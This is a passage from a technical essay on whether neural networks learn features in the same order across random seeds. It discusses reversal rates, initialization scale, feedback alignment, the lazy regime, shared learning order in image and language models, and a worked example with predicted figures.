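The test needs far fewer runs if we reuse the same initial weights at both scales. In the narrow two-layer network from the earlier table, with a 5% gap, the reversal rate falls from 33% to 18% when the initialization scale drops from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. Detecting that fall reliably takes about 130 runs per scale if each scale uses new seeds. Instead, we can draw 60 sets of initial weights, train from each, then divide the same initial weights by 32 and train again. We expect about 20 reversals in the first set of runs and 11 in the second.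 The reversal condition allows changes in only one direction, so about nine runs should switch to learning the stronger feature first, and none should switch to the weaker. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all nine going toward the stronger feature would be 0.2%. Full-batch training keeps minibatch noise out of the comparison.

If widening the gap in feature strength makes the learning order stable, that also supports the diagnosis. A gap of 20% should remove most reversals in the same narrow network, but at order 3, with one random overlap per feature, many reversals would remain even at a strength ratio of 2.

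We can also swap the two features' strengths in the data, so that the weaker becomes the stronger. If the network still learns the same feature first in most runs, something other than strength favours that feature. It might have a higher input variance, or the architecture might give it a larger initial overlap, as appears to happen for colour in Hermann and Lampinen's images.

### Reversals that ties do not cause

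**Feedback alignment.** Ordinary training sends the error backwards through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment sends it through fixed random weights instead. Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, study a two-layer network whose feedback weights line up with the data's modes. In our notation, with g for a mode's feedback weight,

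dc/dt = g(s − cd)  and  dd/dt = c(s − cd).

The first layer now grows even if the second layer starts at zero, so there is no exponential phase. Starting from zero, the learning time is proportional to (gs)^(−2/3), so the network first learns the mode with the larger product gs. If one mode is 5% weaker than another, a feedback weight 5.3% larger is enough to reverse their order, and smaller starting weights do not prevent this. The test therefore needs a separate seed for the feedback weights.

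Girotti and colleagues also prove that some starting points make weak modes learn before strong ones. This requires d(0) − c(0)²/(2g) to be below −1.5(s²/g)^(1/3) for every mode, and c(0) to be very close to an unstable balance point. (The paper prints s^(3/2) in this condition, but its discriminant gives s^(2/3).) When g = 1 and d(0) − c(0)²/(2g) = −3, a mode of strength 2 takes 29% longer to leave its balance point than a mode of strength 1.

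That result concerns the first-layer weight. At the balance point, cd already equals s, so the network's output is correct at the start. In the example, the learned strength of the stronger mode starts at 2, falls to −2.8 and then returns to 2. An experimenter who records only the first crossing of the halfway mark would count both modes as already learned at the start. Girotti and colleagues add that such starts are unlikely, especially for strong modes, and that setting d(0) to c(0)²/(2g) avoids them.

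In the lazy regime, the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model. George and colleagues induce this regime by multiplying the change in the network's output by a factor α and dividing the step size by α². In their solvable model, a feature's learning speed in this regime depends on its input variance and starting value, but not on its strength. Suppose one feature has input variance 2 and strength 1, and another has input variance 1 and strength 2. If both start at the same small value, ordinary training learns the stronger feature first, and lazy training learns the weaker one first. The lazy order is stable across seeds, but it does not follow the strengths.

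The effect was milder on photographs, when George and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with α = 1 and α = 100. Both runs learned typical examples before unusual ones, but the ranking was less pronounced at α = 100. To detect the lazy regime, they measured the share of ReLU units that kept their initial on-or-off state and how closely the network's internal representation matched its initial one. Both measures stayed close to 1 throughout training at α = 100.

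An accuracy threshold can favour the feature with easier test examples, just as an absolute threshold can favour one feature. Repeating the count at 50% and 80% of each feature's own final value shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

### The shared learning order in image networks

Studies of real networks usually track when a network learns each example, because nobody has a list of the features in a photograph. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained groups of networks with different starting weights and batches. At each stage of training, they computed the share of networks that classified each image correctly. Most of these shares are near 0 or 1 if the networks learn in the same order, and cluster around the average accuracy if they learn independently.

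On ImageNet, the shares of 27 ResNet-50 networks that classified each image correctly stayed clustered near 0 and 1 throughout training. An image's accessibility score is its share averaged over training, so images that networks learn early have high scores.

| Groups compared | Correlation of accessibility scores |
|---|---|
| Two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | 0.97 |
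| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | 0.87 |
| Small convolutional networks and AdaBoost, a method without neural networks (CIFAR-10) | 0.35 |

The first figure overstates how well two single networks agree, because each score is an average over 13 networks. If a single network's score is a shared part plus independent noise, the correlation between two networks is about 0.88. If the scores are also normally distributed, two networks would rank a random pair of images in opposite orders about 15% of the time. Networks that share a strong overall order can therefore still disagree about the order of many pairs of images of similar difficulty.

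Hacohen and colleagues also varied the data sample. They split the training images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, into 60 parts of 1,000 and trained a group of 100 networks on each. All 60 groups learned the images in a common test set in almost the same order.

Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, replicated the shared order with five networks and a stricter measure. They divided the number of images that all five networks classified correctly by the number that at least one did. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was well above the smallest value that the networks' accuracies allow, both for five copies of one architecture and across four different architectures. That minimum is a weak baseline, because five independent networks with 80% accuracy would score 33%, while the minimum is 0%. They report in an appendix that agreement also exceeds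 the level expected from independent networks.

### Do equal strengths explain the exceptions?

Hacohen and colleagues found no shared order in three cases: two overlapping Gaussian clouds, artificial images of striped patches, and photographs with random labels. Later work found none in whitened photographs either. The explanations probably differ between cases.

The principal components of a data set are the directions in which its inputs vary most. *Principal Components Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2021) shows that wide linear networks with standard starting weights learn fastest along the largest components, whatever the labels are. The networks' learning equations reduce to those of a one-layer network, so this is another example of the lazy regime, and here input variance sets the learning speed.

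The pattern partly carries over to nonlinear networks. The learning orders of linear and nonlinear networks had a correlation of 0.85. Hacohen and Weinshall also counted how many principal components a linear classifier needs to classify each image correctly. This count had a correlation of −0.93 with the accessibility score, so networks tended to learn an image earlier if it needed fewer components.

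In two-layer linear networks trained on cats and dogs, whitening the images caused the correlation between the learning orders of two groups of networks to collapse. In VGG-19, a deep nonlinear network trained on CIFAR-10, whitening had much less effect on the order over all images, though it roughly halved the correlation for the fifth of images that the networks learned fastest.

The shared order in the linear networks probably collapses because standard starting weights give each network random initial predictions. On natural images, these predictions fade first along the largest components, in the same way for every seed. On whitened images, they fade equally fast in all directions, so which images a network gets right early depends on its random start. Equal feature strengths can't explain the collapse, because whitening equalizes the input variances, while the strengths measure correlations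 with the labels and can still differ. A task with two classes also has essentially one mode. If the random initial predictions are the cause, much smaller starting weights should bring the shared order back, because every run would then grow along the same mode from almost nothing. Hacohen and Weinshall used a standard initialization for these networks, so their experiment doesn't test this.

The Gaussian clouds probably fail for the same reason. The two classes have means of 0 and 0.1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, and each class has a variance of 1 in every direction. The data therefore have one useful direction, with a total variance of about 8.7, and 3,071 noise directions with a variance of 1 each, so there is only one feature and no other feature for it to tie with.

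The striped patches do contain ties. Their 12 classes combine three colours with four orientations. Exchanging two colour channels leaves the task unchanged, and a network's starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every channel, so each colour is equally likely to be learned first. One could test this explanation by making one colour fainter in all the images. If the ties cause the disagreement, the networks should then agree on when they learn that colour.

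With random labels, Hacohen and colleagues found no shared order on 2,500 photographs of small mammals, but Pliushch and colleagues found one on CIFAR-10. The principal-component result is a reason to expect some agreement between seeds, since it implies that learning speed does not depend on the labels. But the two studies used different networks, data and measures, so they may not have studied the same phenomenon.

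### Language models

Van der Wal and colleagues varied starting weights and batches together in their 50 language models of 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy and linguistic knowledge followed similar curves across seeds, with most of the improvement after about 1,000 training steps. Seeds agreed less on individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between two seeds was about 0.7 around step 1,000 and about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards.

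These results support a shared sequence of broad phases. They can't show the order of two abilities that appear close together, because the task evaluations jump from step 1,000 to 3,000 and then to 13,000. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers with sudden spikes in the error. An experimenter should check for such failures before counting a run as a reversal.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares seeds within a model family by tracking which kinds of text contribute most and least to training. Runs that differed only in their starting weights went through the same broad transitions at similar stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of a small language model by how its attention heads respond to different kinds of token. Overall development was similar across seeds, and the largest differences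 appeared late, after the responses to different patterns had begun to separate.

In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three seeds gave similar accuracy on most of 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and one combination in ten differed by more than 0.16. These figures measure accuracy rather than learning order, and even if they measured order, three runs would leave a reversal rate of up to 63% possible. None of these studies reports reversal rates for pairs of close features, so they give no direct estimate of how often changing a language model's seed changes the order in which it learns such features.

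### One case from start to finish

Our example is a two-layer linear network with 100 hidden units that learns two features, of strengths 1.00 and 0.95. The inputs are whitened and the labels have no noise. We train it on 10,000 examples, with batches of 32 in shuffled order, a step size of 0.001 and an initialization scale of 10⁻³. The figures below are predictions from the earlier formulas, not experimental results.

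We measure the projection onto each feature's mode and count the feature as learned when the projection reaches half its final strength. The two features should reach this threshold after about 3,450 and 3,610 steps, so we record every 10 steps and plan 60 runs for each source of randomness.

| What varies between runs | Predicted reversal rate | Expected reversals in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 7% | 4 |
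| Data sample, from a typical start | under 1% | 0 |
| Batch order | close to 0% | 0 |
| All three | 10% | 6 |

When only the starting weights vary, the mean delay between learning the two features is about 155 steps, with a standard deviation of about 100. The ratio of mean to standard deviation, about 1.5, corresponds to the predicted reversal rate of 7%. If the order reversed in 4 of 60 runs, the true rate would be below 15% at 95% confidence.

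The starting weights are the main cause, so the next step is to divide the same 60 starts by 32. This lowers the initialization scale to 10⁻⁶ and the predicted reversal rate to about one in 2,000, so all four reversed runs should switch order. At the original scale, widening the gap to 10% should lower the rate to about 0.1%. In a three-layer network, we would expect a rate of at least 22%, and nearly all of the reversed runs would stay reversed after the weights shrank.

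The remaining checks rule out other causes. The network trains with ordinary gradients, and each feature starts at about 0.1% of its final strength, far from the lazy regime. The threshold affects the count. With varying starting weights, the predicted rate falls from 17% at a threshold of 10% to 7% at 50% and 3% at 80%, but the stronger feature leads in most runs at all three thresholds.

If the runs match these predictions, the experimenter can say that the network learns the feature of strength 1.00 first in about nine out of ten new runs, counting a feature as learned when it reaches half its final strength. With six reversals in 60 runs, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 19%.
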